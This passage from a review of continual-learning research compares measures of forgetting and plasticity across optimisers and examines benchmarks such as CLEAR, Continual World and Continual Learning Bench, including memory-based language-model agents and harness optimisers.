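- Relearning is the time the network took to master the first task originally, divided by the time it takes the second time.
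- Activation overlap is the average product of the hidden units' activations on two examples.
- Pairwise interference is the change in the error on one example after an update on another. It records the actual change, which the inner product of gradients only estimates.

A small network learned to recognise ones and twos, then threes and fours, then repeated both tasks. It moved on each time its running accuracy had stayed at 90% for five steps. The optimisers were plain gradient descent, gradient descent with momentum, Adam, and RMSProp, which scales each weight's step by a running average of its recent squared gradients. Their ranks over 500 runs, with 1 for the least forgetting, were:

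| Measure | Plain | RMSProp | Momentum | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | 2 | 1 | 3= | 3= |
| Relearning | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Activation overlap | 1= | 3 | 1= | 4 |
| Pairwise interference | 1 | 2 | 3= | 3= |

On the digit problem, the ranking of optimisers changed with the measure. RMSProp was clearly best on retention but third on overlap, while momentum was joint last on retention and joint first on overlap. Adam did badly on every measure. The ranking changed further with the problem. On a simulated car that has to rock its way up a hill, plain gradient descent had the most pairwise interference and Adam tied for the least, the reverse of the digit results. On images of clothing, retention was below 0.001 for every optimiser, so it could not separate them, though relearning could.

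The relearning ratio is also flawed because it can penalize an optimizer for learning a task quickly the first time. RMSProp needed 60 steps to master the first task and 49 to master it again, while plain gradient descent needed 106 and 52. RMSProp relearned the task in fewer steps but ranks lower on the ratio. Benchmarks that report the ratio should also report the step counts.

Ashley and colleagues recommend reporting retention and relearning together, with pairwise interference as a substitute where a problem has no separate tasks. They advise against relying on activation overlap alone. They compared optimisers on shallow networks, so the study doesn't show how much the choice of measure would change the ranking of methods such as EWC and replay.

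### Objections

One objection is that researchers don't agree on the formulas. "Stable rank" already had two definitions when *Vision Transformers that Never Stop Learning* (2026) added a third, Σσ_k²/σ_1². The adaptive linearity paper calculates "feature rank" from the weight matrices instead of the activations. Wang's 99% rank sums the squared singular values, whereas Dohare's sums the singular values. For a layer with normalised singular values of 0.90, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, Dohare's version gives 4 and Wang's gives 1. A benchmark could solve this by giving everyone the same code.

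Differences between layers are harder to correct for. In Hernandez-Garcia's model with 53 million parameters, more than 95% of the units in the eighth layer were dormant, and an average over the whole network would dilute that. Reporting every layer avoids this but makes networks of different depths hard to compare. The definition of a dormant unit also changes with the architecture. In these models, a unit counts as dormant if it has very little activity compared with the rest of its layer, because their activation function rarely outputs exactly zero.

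There is also no value of these measures that counts as good. *PRIME* (2026), a study of drones that provide emergency communications, compares a standard learning algorithm with one that resets units. The standard algorithm kept a higher effective rank (9 to 10, against about 7) but did not learn a better policy. The researchers suspect that noise from dormant units inflated its rank. A variant of their method had almost the same share of dormant units as the full version, but its performance dropped abruptly during training. Even a reliable measure of plasticity would be ambiguous, since Cheng found that networks with higher local redundancy also forgot slightly more (a correlation of 0.13).

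The extra computing time is a weaker objection. Training on 500 Continual ImageNet tasks took 81 minutes. Measuring local redundancy once per task added 80 seconds, counting dormant units added 290 seconds, and measuring weight norm added 1.5 seconds. Computing gradients for every old task at every step, as GEM requires, is slow, but a benchmark can compute them only occasionally.

Researchers may also start optimizing for a measure once it is published. Robine and colleagues found that resetting dormant units with ReDo made a network less accurate on CIFAR-100 than one without ReDo. In the ImageNet tests, ReDo had left many other units always on. Optimizing for a measure can also help. When they adjusted each unit's threshold so that it fired for about half the inputs, accuracy on Continual ImageNet rose from 88.8% to 89.8%. In both cases, accuracy on new tasks showed whether the intervention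 had helped.

Outsiders can't compute ranks or gradients for a closed commercial model. This hardly affects the split and permuted benchmarks, since researchers train the networks themselves, but closed systems have to be judged by their behaviour. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) judges learning by how much a system improves with experience. It requires tasks on which every system starts well below the maximum score, so that an already strong model isn't mistaken for a fast learner.

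### Earlier attempts at fuller reporting

Díaz-Rodríguez, Filliat and colleagues (2018), in *Don't forget, there is more than forgetting*, tried to combine everything in one score. They put seven criteria on a scale from 0 to 1: accuracy throughout training, retention, positive backward transfer, forward transfer, model size, storage of old examples, and computation. The score is a weighted average. They applied it to CIFAR-100 in ten steps of ten classes, with these results:

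| Method | Accuracy | Score, equal weights | Score, 40% weight on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning | 0.383 | 0.514 | 0.553 |
| Retraining on all data so far | 0.723 | 0.513 | 0.622 |
| EWC | 0.594 | 0.489 | 0.645 |
| Synaptic intelligence | 0.580 | 0.486 | 0.637 |
| LwF | 0.528 | 0.577 | 0.655 |

When the combined score weights every measure equally, finetuning beats EWC, synaptic intelligence and full retraining, because it gets the maximum score for storing nothing and never growing. With more weight on accuracy, finetuning comes last. Forward transfer was 0.1 for all five methods, so it did not affect the ranking. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues call the combined score optional and think it is most meaningful when a community has agreed on its weights.

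In *CLEVA-Compass*, Mundt, Lang and colleagues (2021) rejected a single list of requirements because different applications need different things. Their compass is a diagram that researchers fill in for each method. A star in the middle marks the setting, such as whether the method stores examples, uses several models or expects unknown classes. An outer ring marks which of fifteen quantities the researchers reported, including task order, training steps, memory, computation, forgetting and transfer. The compass doesn't rank methods, and a fuller diagram doesn't mean a better method. Mundt, Lang and colleagues filled it in for five methods, including A-GEM and VCL, and showed how much their experiments differed even though all had used similar image datasets.

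None of the fifteen quantities describes representations or interference between gradients, although Mundt and colleagues left room for more measures as the field matured.

Neither proposal seems to have become standard practice. Three years after the combined score was proposed, *Reviewing continual learning from the perspective of human-level intelligence* (2021) still found no consensus on metrics and an almost exclusive focus on forgetting. Liu and colleagues measured interference in 2026 to explain why their optimiser works, but they summarise their Split CIFAR-100 results with only average and final accuracy. Parts of the idea appear in reinforcement learning, where *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes benchmarks that report performance, retention, transfer and, increasingly, resource use.

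### What to report routinely

The evidence supports reporting tests of outcomes alongside the accuracy matrix and the figures for memory and computation. One is probe accuracy on each old task at the end of the sequence, compared with that of a network never trained on that task, the control Hess's group used. Another is the number of steps needed to relearn an old task, which also distinguishes between methods whose retention is zero.

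The third is a direct test of plasticity, like the one Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues used. The experimenter trains a copy of the network on a held-out task for a fixed budget, compares it with a fresh network, and discards the copy. This test matters most for long sequences. These tests measure things a user might want, and their results mean much the same thing in any architecture.

Effective rank, dead units, firing rates, weight norm, CKA and gradient inner products are better kept as diagnostics. Once an outcome test has shown that one method learned or forgot more than another, they can help explain why, provided the researcher states the formula, the layer and the number of examples. Gradient inner products describe a single step well but a whole run poorly. Optimisation readiness has the best predictive record of these measures, but only on networks with at most 100 units per layer,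 and it needs labels that would also allow the direct test. Local redundancy is useful mainly when the next task is unknown, and its advantage over validation loss has so far been small.

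## Do later benchmarks measure what these miss?

Better metrics still depend on the sequence of tasks they are applied to, and a deployed model will rarely encounter shuffled pixels or arbitrary groups of classes. Several groups have therefore built new sequences, which differ in what changes over time and what researchers measure.

### Ten years of photographs

*The CLEAR Benchmark* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2022) uses images that reflect changes over time. The researchers sorted 7.8 million images uploaded to the photo site Flickr between 2004 and 2014 by upload date and cut the sequence into 11 equal periods. For every period except the first, they collected 300 labelled images in each of 11 classes. Ten of the classes, including computers, cameras, dresses and cosplay, change in appearance over a decade, and the eleventh is a background class. The classes stay the same, so the benchmark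 is domain-incremental.

The usual test would hold back 30% of each period's images. Lin and colleagues also tried training on all of a period's images and testing on the next period's, which then became the new training set. The score is the average of the entries R(i,i+1), just above the diagonal of the accuracy matrix. This method uses every labelled image for both training and testing, but it leaves no unseen images from earlier periods, so it can't measure forgetting. Average accuracies on the next period, in percent, were:

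| Method | Network trained from scratch | Linear classifier on pretrained features |
|---|---|---|
| GDumb | 67.4 | 85.8 |
| EWC | 77.1 | 91.1 |
| Replay | 78.1 | 91.4 |
| LwF | 78.8 | 91.2 |

GDumb, which had beaten specialised replay methods on Split CIFAR-10, came last. It trains a new network for each period and so discards what it learned from earlier periods, which is a loss when the world changes slowly. However, the benchmark still has the problem of frozen pretrained features. When Lin and colleagues pretrained a network without labels on the 700,000 images of the first period and froze it, the three methods other than GDumb scored within 0.3 points of one another.

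Forgetting almost disappears on this benchmark. In the ordinary test on held-out images, the EWC network averaged 76.6% on the period it had just trained on and 76.5% on earlier ones. A linear classifier on the pretrained features, trained only on the newest period, scored 91.6% and 91.7% respectively, so it showed no measurable forgetting even without any protection against it. Generalising to future periods was harder, as a classifier trained on the first labelled period scored about 90% on that period and 82% on the last.

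### Robot tasks and the speed of learning

Forward transfer on the split benchmarks describes accuracy on a task before training on it. Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2021), in *Continual World*, measured how fast an agent learns the task instead. Their setting is reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. A simulated robot arm learns ten jobs, such as hammering, closing a window and pulling out a peg, for a million steps each, and then goes through all ten again. Forward transfer on job i is

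FT_i = (AUC_i − AUC_i^b) / (1 − AUC_i^b)

where AUC_i is the average success rate while the arm trains on the job, and AUC_i^b is the same average for a fresh network that trains on that job alone. If the averages were 0.5 and 0.4, forward transfer would be 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17.

They also estimated how much transfer to expect. For every pair of jobs, they trained a network on the first job, then on the second, and recorded the forward transfer. Few pairs had negative transfer, and some jobs, such as pulling out the peg, went faster after almost any other. For each job in the sequence they then took the transfer from the best single earlier job. The average was 0.46, which a network that remembered everything useful should at least match. Results over the twenty-job sequence were:

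| Method | Final success rate | Forgetting | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Equal penalty on all weights | 0.43 | 0.02 | −0.71 |
| EWC | 0.60 | 0.02 | −0.17 |
| PackNet | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| Replay of all past experience | 0.12 | 0.07 | −1.34 |

EWC almost eliminated forgetting but learned new tasks more slowly than a fresh network would. Replay, one of the strongest approaches on image benchmarks, failed even with unlimited storage. No method came near 0.46.

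Surprisingly, finetuning's forward transfer fell from 0.32 on the first pass through the ten tasks to 0.08 on the second, although the network had already trained on every task. Wołczyk and colleagues suggest that the network may have lost plasticity, or that the continual learning set-up may have interfered with exploration. For example, at each switch between tasks, the agent empties its store of recent experience and starts again from random movements. Success rates can't distinguish between these explanations, but effective rank or the number of dead units might have helped.

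Continual World also gives the network a separate output head for each task and signals when the task changes. The network couldn't identify the task from the twelve numbers it observes. Scores also depend on the software version. *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Modulating Masks* (2022) notes that a later release fixed faults in the original tasks' reward functions.

Newer suites offer more realism or more control. *CRoSS* (Denker, 2026) simulates a wheeled robot and a jointed arm with realistic physics and sensors. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (Seth, Shah and colleagues, 2026) presents a grid world in which an agent combines objects to make a goal object. Its maps, objects and recipes can vary separately. With more varied tasks, agents lost less performance when the tasks changed. Over a sequence of ten sets of tasks, though,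 agents trained on very varied tasks levelled off on new sets while they kept improving on old ones. An average over all tasks would hide the difference between these two trends.

Besides success, Seth and colleagues measured the error in the agents' predictions of future reward. At the first change of tasks, this error was smaller in agents that had trained on more varied tasks. That supports their explanation that variety leads to better predictions, although they didn't probe the agents' representations directly.

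### The case against incremental classification

Mitchell, Alliegro and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning Should Move Beyond Incremental Classification*, argue that the field relies too heavily on sequences of new classes. The group includes van de Ven and Tuytelaars, who helped define the three test conditions. They accept that the standard set-up is reproducible and simple, but doubt that methods designed for it will work elsewhere. They give four examples:

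- One way to describe a facial expression is to record which of 12 muscle regions are active. iCaRL chooses the images it stores by comparing them with the average of their class. If every combination of regions counts as a class, there are 4,096 classes, and with 32 regions there would be 4.3 billion.
- A robot arm may have to keep its hand on the surface of a sphere to avoid collisions. Even the small weight changes that EWC allows could move the hand off the surface.
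- A robot pushing a box has to allow for the weight inside it. The centre of mass can lie anywhere, so there are no separate tasks to label, and the robot must infer the position from how the box moves. Some forgetting is useful here, because old behaviour based on sparse data may need correcting.
- In the strategy game StarCraft II, players wall off their bases because an opponent might attack early with a swarm of cheap units. Since good players defend against it, the attack is rare in recorded games, and a replay memory would hold few examples of the reason for the wall.

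Based on these cases, they recommend that researchers attach a time to each data point and state how similar they expect data from nearby times to be. They also recommend checking whether results depend on the order of the data and developing ways to represent tasks as points in a continuous space.

Mitchell and colleagues also want researchers to choose deliberately whether to measure similarity between weights, data or the functions that networks compute. Similarity can be one-sided. A memory of examples from tasks A and B covers new data from B alone, but a memory of examples from B alone doesn't cover new data from both. They also recommend training networks to model the data as well as classify them. Such a network could generate its own examples of old tasks and recognise unfamiliar inputs.

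The paper identifies assumptions that could fail, but it reports no experiments, so it doesn't show how much performance would suffer. It also doesn't propose a benchmark, although the sphere example suggests that one would have to count how often the hand left the surface, because a low average error could hide a few dangerous movements.

### Continual Learning Bench

Researchers at UC Berkeley, the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the company Snorkel AI released *Continual Learning Bench* in June 2026 to test systems built on large language models. Its six tasks cover bug fixing, radio monitoring, disease studies, database queries, poker and sales forecasting. Each task is a sequence of 12 to 120 problems, which the benchmark calls instances. Every task has to meet three criteria:

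1. Headroom: every system must start well below the maximum score, because the task depends on facts that general training can't supply.
2. Shared structure: the instances must have something in common that a system can discover and reuse, such as the layout of a codebase or an opponent's habits.
3. Informative feedback: earlier instances must produce evidence that helps with later ones, such as error messages or test results.

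These criteria rule out benchmarks that string together questions from existing tests. In the talk *Beyond Static Intelligence*, Asawa (2026), the benchmark's lead author, gives the example of competition mathematics problems, where solving one needn't help with the next. Split CIFAR-100 would fail the headroom criterion for a pretrained network, which can recognise most of the classes before the sequence begins.

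In the database task, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar collection of product reviews. Table and column names are obscure, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other products. The agent can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A correct answer after q queries scores 1 − q/15, and a wrong answer scores 0. One question asks how many verified purchases there are in electronics. An agent that already knows which table and column to use needs one query and scores 0.93, while one that has to find out might need three and score 0.80.

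After question 20, the database changes. A new column holds the updated electronics prices, but the old column remains, so an agent that relies on its notes gets a plausible but wrong answer. Other changes rename a table and split the review dates into years and months.

To separate learning from initial ability, the researchers run each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once with its memory wiped before every instance. The gain on instance t is the difference between the two rewards, r_t(with memory) − r_t(without). To compare tasks with different scales, they divide the average gain by the room for improvement:

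normalised gain = (r̄_with − r̄_without) / (r_max − r̄_without)

Suppose memory raises one system's score from 0.70 to 0.73 and another's from 0.20 to 0.50, where the maximum is 1. The first system still scores higher, but its normalised gain, the share of the possible improvement it achieved, is 10%, compared with 37.5% for the second. Continual World calculates forward transfer the same way, except that its baseline is a fresh network instead of a memory-wiped copy of the system.

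The simplest system keeps the whole history in the model's context, the text it reads before answering. The notepad system has the model maintain its own notes. Mem0 extracts facts automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant, ACE maintains a list of lessons, and Claude Code is a coding agent that shortens its history when it gets too long. Reward is also normalised, with GPT-5.4 without memory as zero. Averages over the six tasks were:

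| Model and system | Gain (%) | Reward (%) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, full history | 25.4 ± 3.6 | 22.3 | $30.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 23.9 ± 5.7 | 19.0 | $38.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, notepad | 18.2 ± 3.4 | 3.5 | $31.5 |
| GPT-5.4, full history | 20.1 ± 9.1 | 20.1 | $18.4 |
| GPT-5.4, Mem0 | 20.2 ± 5.9 | 15.1 | $18.3 |
| GPT-5.4, ACE | 8.6 ± 2.5 | 4.6 | $62.8 |
| GPT-5.4, notepad | 7.8 ± 3.0 | 8.0 | $14.3 |

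Keeping the full history beat the notepad with both models and beat ACE at less than a third of the cost. Mem0 matched the full history's gain when both used the same model, but their results differed by task. Mem0 earned more on the database (17.2 against 13.9 out of 40) and less on radio monitoring (33.8 against 46.2 out of 90).

Memory sometimes made performance worse. Over 120 poker hands, Claude Sonnet 4.6 won 115 big blinds (the standard unit of betting) with a notepad and 317 without any memory. In the disease studies, seven of the twelve systems earned less with memory than without it, although three of those differences were smaller than their standard errors.

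The researchers also split gain into stability and plasticity. Stability is the gain on the first instance after conditions change, when the system can use only older experience, and plasticity is the gain on the rest. Each is weighted by its share of the instances. Only 2 of the 40 database questions are the first under a new set of conditions, and the earlier of the two comes before the agent has any experience. Stability therefore has to be small on this task, and a low value is weak evidence that a system retains little.

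Asawa warns that sequences of this length may not expose the limits of keeping everything in context. The models are also from early 2026, and newer ones may learn better from experience. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs of a board game.

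### Repeatedly improving an agent

An engineer can also improve an agent by rewriting its harness, which is the prompts, tools and control code around a language model. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi, 2026) tested whether automatic methods for rewriting a harness can be applied more than once without undoing earlier gains. The agent ran on GPT-5.5 throughout and worked on hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work.

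Each method first had 200 attempts to improve the agent on 12 tasks. The researchers then tested the agent on those tasks and on 10 new ones, and gave each method another 200 attempts on all 22. Two simple calculations from their pass rates give the results on the new tasks alone:

| Agent | First 12 tasks, after round 1 | 10 new tasks, after round 1 | All 22 tasks, after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
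| Original agent | 62.5% | 50% | 56.8% |
| GEPA, which rewrites prompts | 70.8% | 35% | 72.7% |
| Meta Harness, which edits code | 66.6% | 70% | 59.1% |
| RELAI-VCL | 79.2% | 65% | 77.3% |

GEPA improved the agent on the tasks it practised on and made it worse on the others. Its prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 in the first round, and much of the new text was lessons about particular tasks. RELAI-VCL rejects any change that makes the agent fail a task it could already do. The researchers, who work at the company that develops RELAI-VCL, attribute its lead at every stage to this rule.

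The evidence for that explanation is weak. The new-task scores are based on 20 trials per agent, two for each task. Meta Harness passed 14, RELAI-VCL 13, the original agent 10 and GEPA 7. RELAI-VCL therefore did no better than Meta Harness on new tasks, and its overall lead after the first round came from the tasks it had practised on. The second-round score pools old and new tasks, so it doesn't show how much of the first round's improvement survived.

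### Measuring a learner whose weights stay fixed

In all the agent experiments on *Continual Learning Bench* and Terminal-Bench, experience changed the model's context, an external memory or the harness, but not the weights. Most of the internal measures used on the older benchmarks therefore have no direct counterpart. Gradient inner products describe the effect of a weight update, which never happens in these experiments. Effective rank and the number of dead units can't change over a run, because the same input always produces the same features.

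Activations depend on the text in the context, so a researcher with access to the model could compare them with and without the accumulated notes, but this would measure the effect of the notes, not a change in the model.

Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* keeps the model fixed and adds tools, skills and specialist helper agents in stages. Agents began to fail tasks they had solved before, with backward transfer as low as −34.7%.

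Behaviour over time is therefore the main evidence of learning, and the control it requires is easy to run on an agent, because the experimenter only has to wipe the memory and run the same model again. For a network, Hess's group had to train a second one on a sequence with one task left out to find out what earlier training contributed. However, *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* points out that outcomes alone can't show that a system works within fixed limits on storage and computation, which is a reason to report costs as *Continual Learning Bench* does.

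Researchers can also read a text memory, which gives them a rough equivalent of a linear probe. Lorica (2026), in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, describes an agent that had stored a rule for every recurring puzzle but loaded only six memory entries before seeing each puzzle. Those six included the right rule on 40 of the 154 occasions when it was available. The agent had kept the knowledge but usually failed to load it, much as a network's features can still separate old classes after its output head has failed.

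Reading the record can also show that an agent failed to use what it retrieved. In one of the disease studies, an agent with relevant notes from earlier studies decided that 28 of the 36 patient groups didn't apply to the current study. It submitted the same survival estimates for all 28 and earned almost nothing.

### Which gaps remain

These benchmarks measure several things the older ones miss. CLEAR uses real change instead of artificial change and tests models on data from after the training period. Continual World compares the speed of learning with that of a fresh network, and *Continual Learning Bench* separates what a system learned from what it already knew. *Continual Learning Bench* also requires tasks that a pretrained model can't solve at the start, whereas frozen pretrained features could do well on Split CIFAR-100.

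Later benchmarks test forgetting less thoroughly, however. CLEAR's test on the next period can't measure forgetting, and in *Continual Learning Bench* only the poker task's standard schedule brings back earlier conditions. The poker opponents return after 30 or more hands, which is too soon to show what an agent would remember after months of use.

The other large gap concerns systems that update their weights. *Continual Learning Bench* accepts them, but its first results include none. Asawa plans to add them, along with longer sequences. Gain will show whether such a system benefits from experience. If the gain shrinks over a long run, researchers will again need probes, relearning tests and a comparison with a fresh network to tell whether the system lost old knowledge, lost access to it or became worse at learning.
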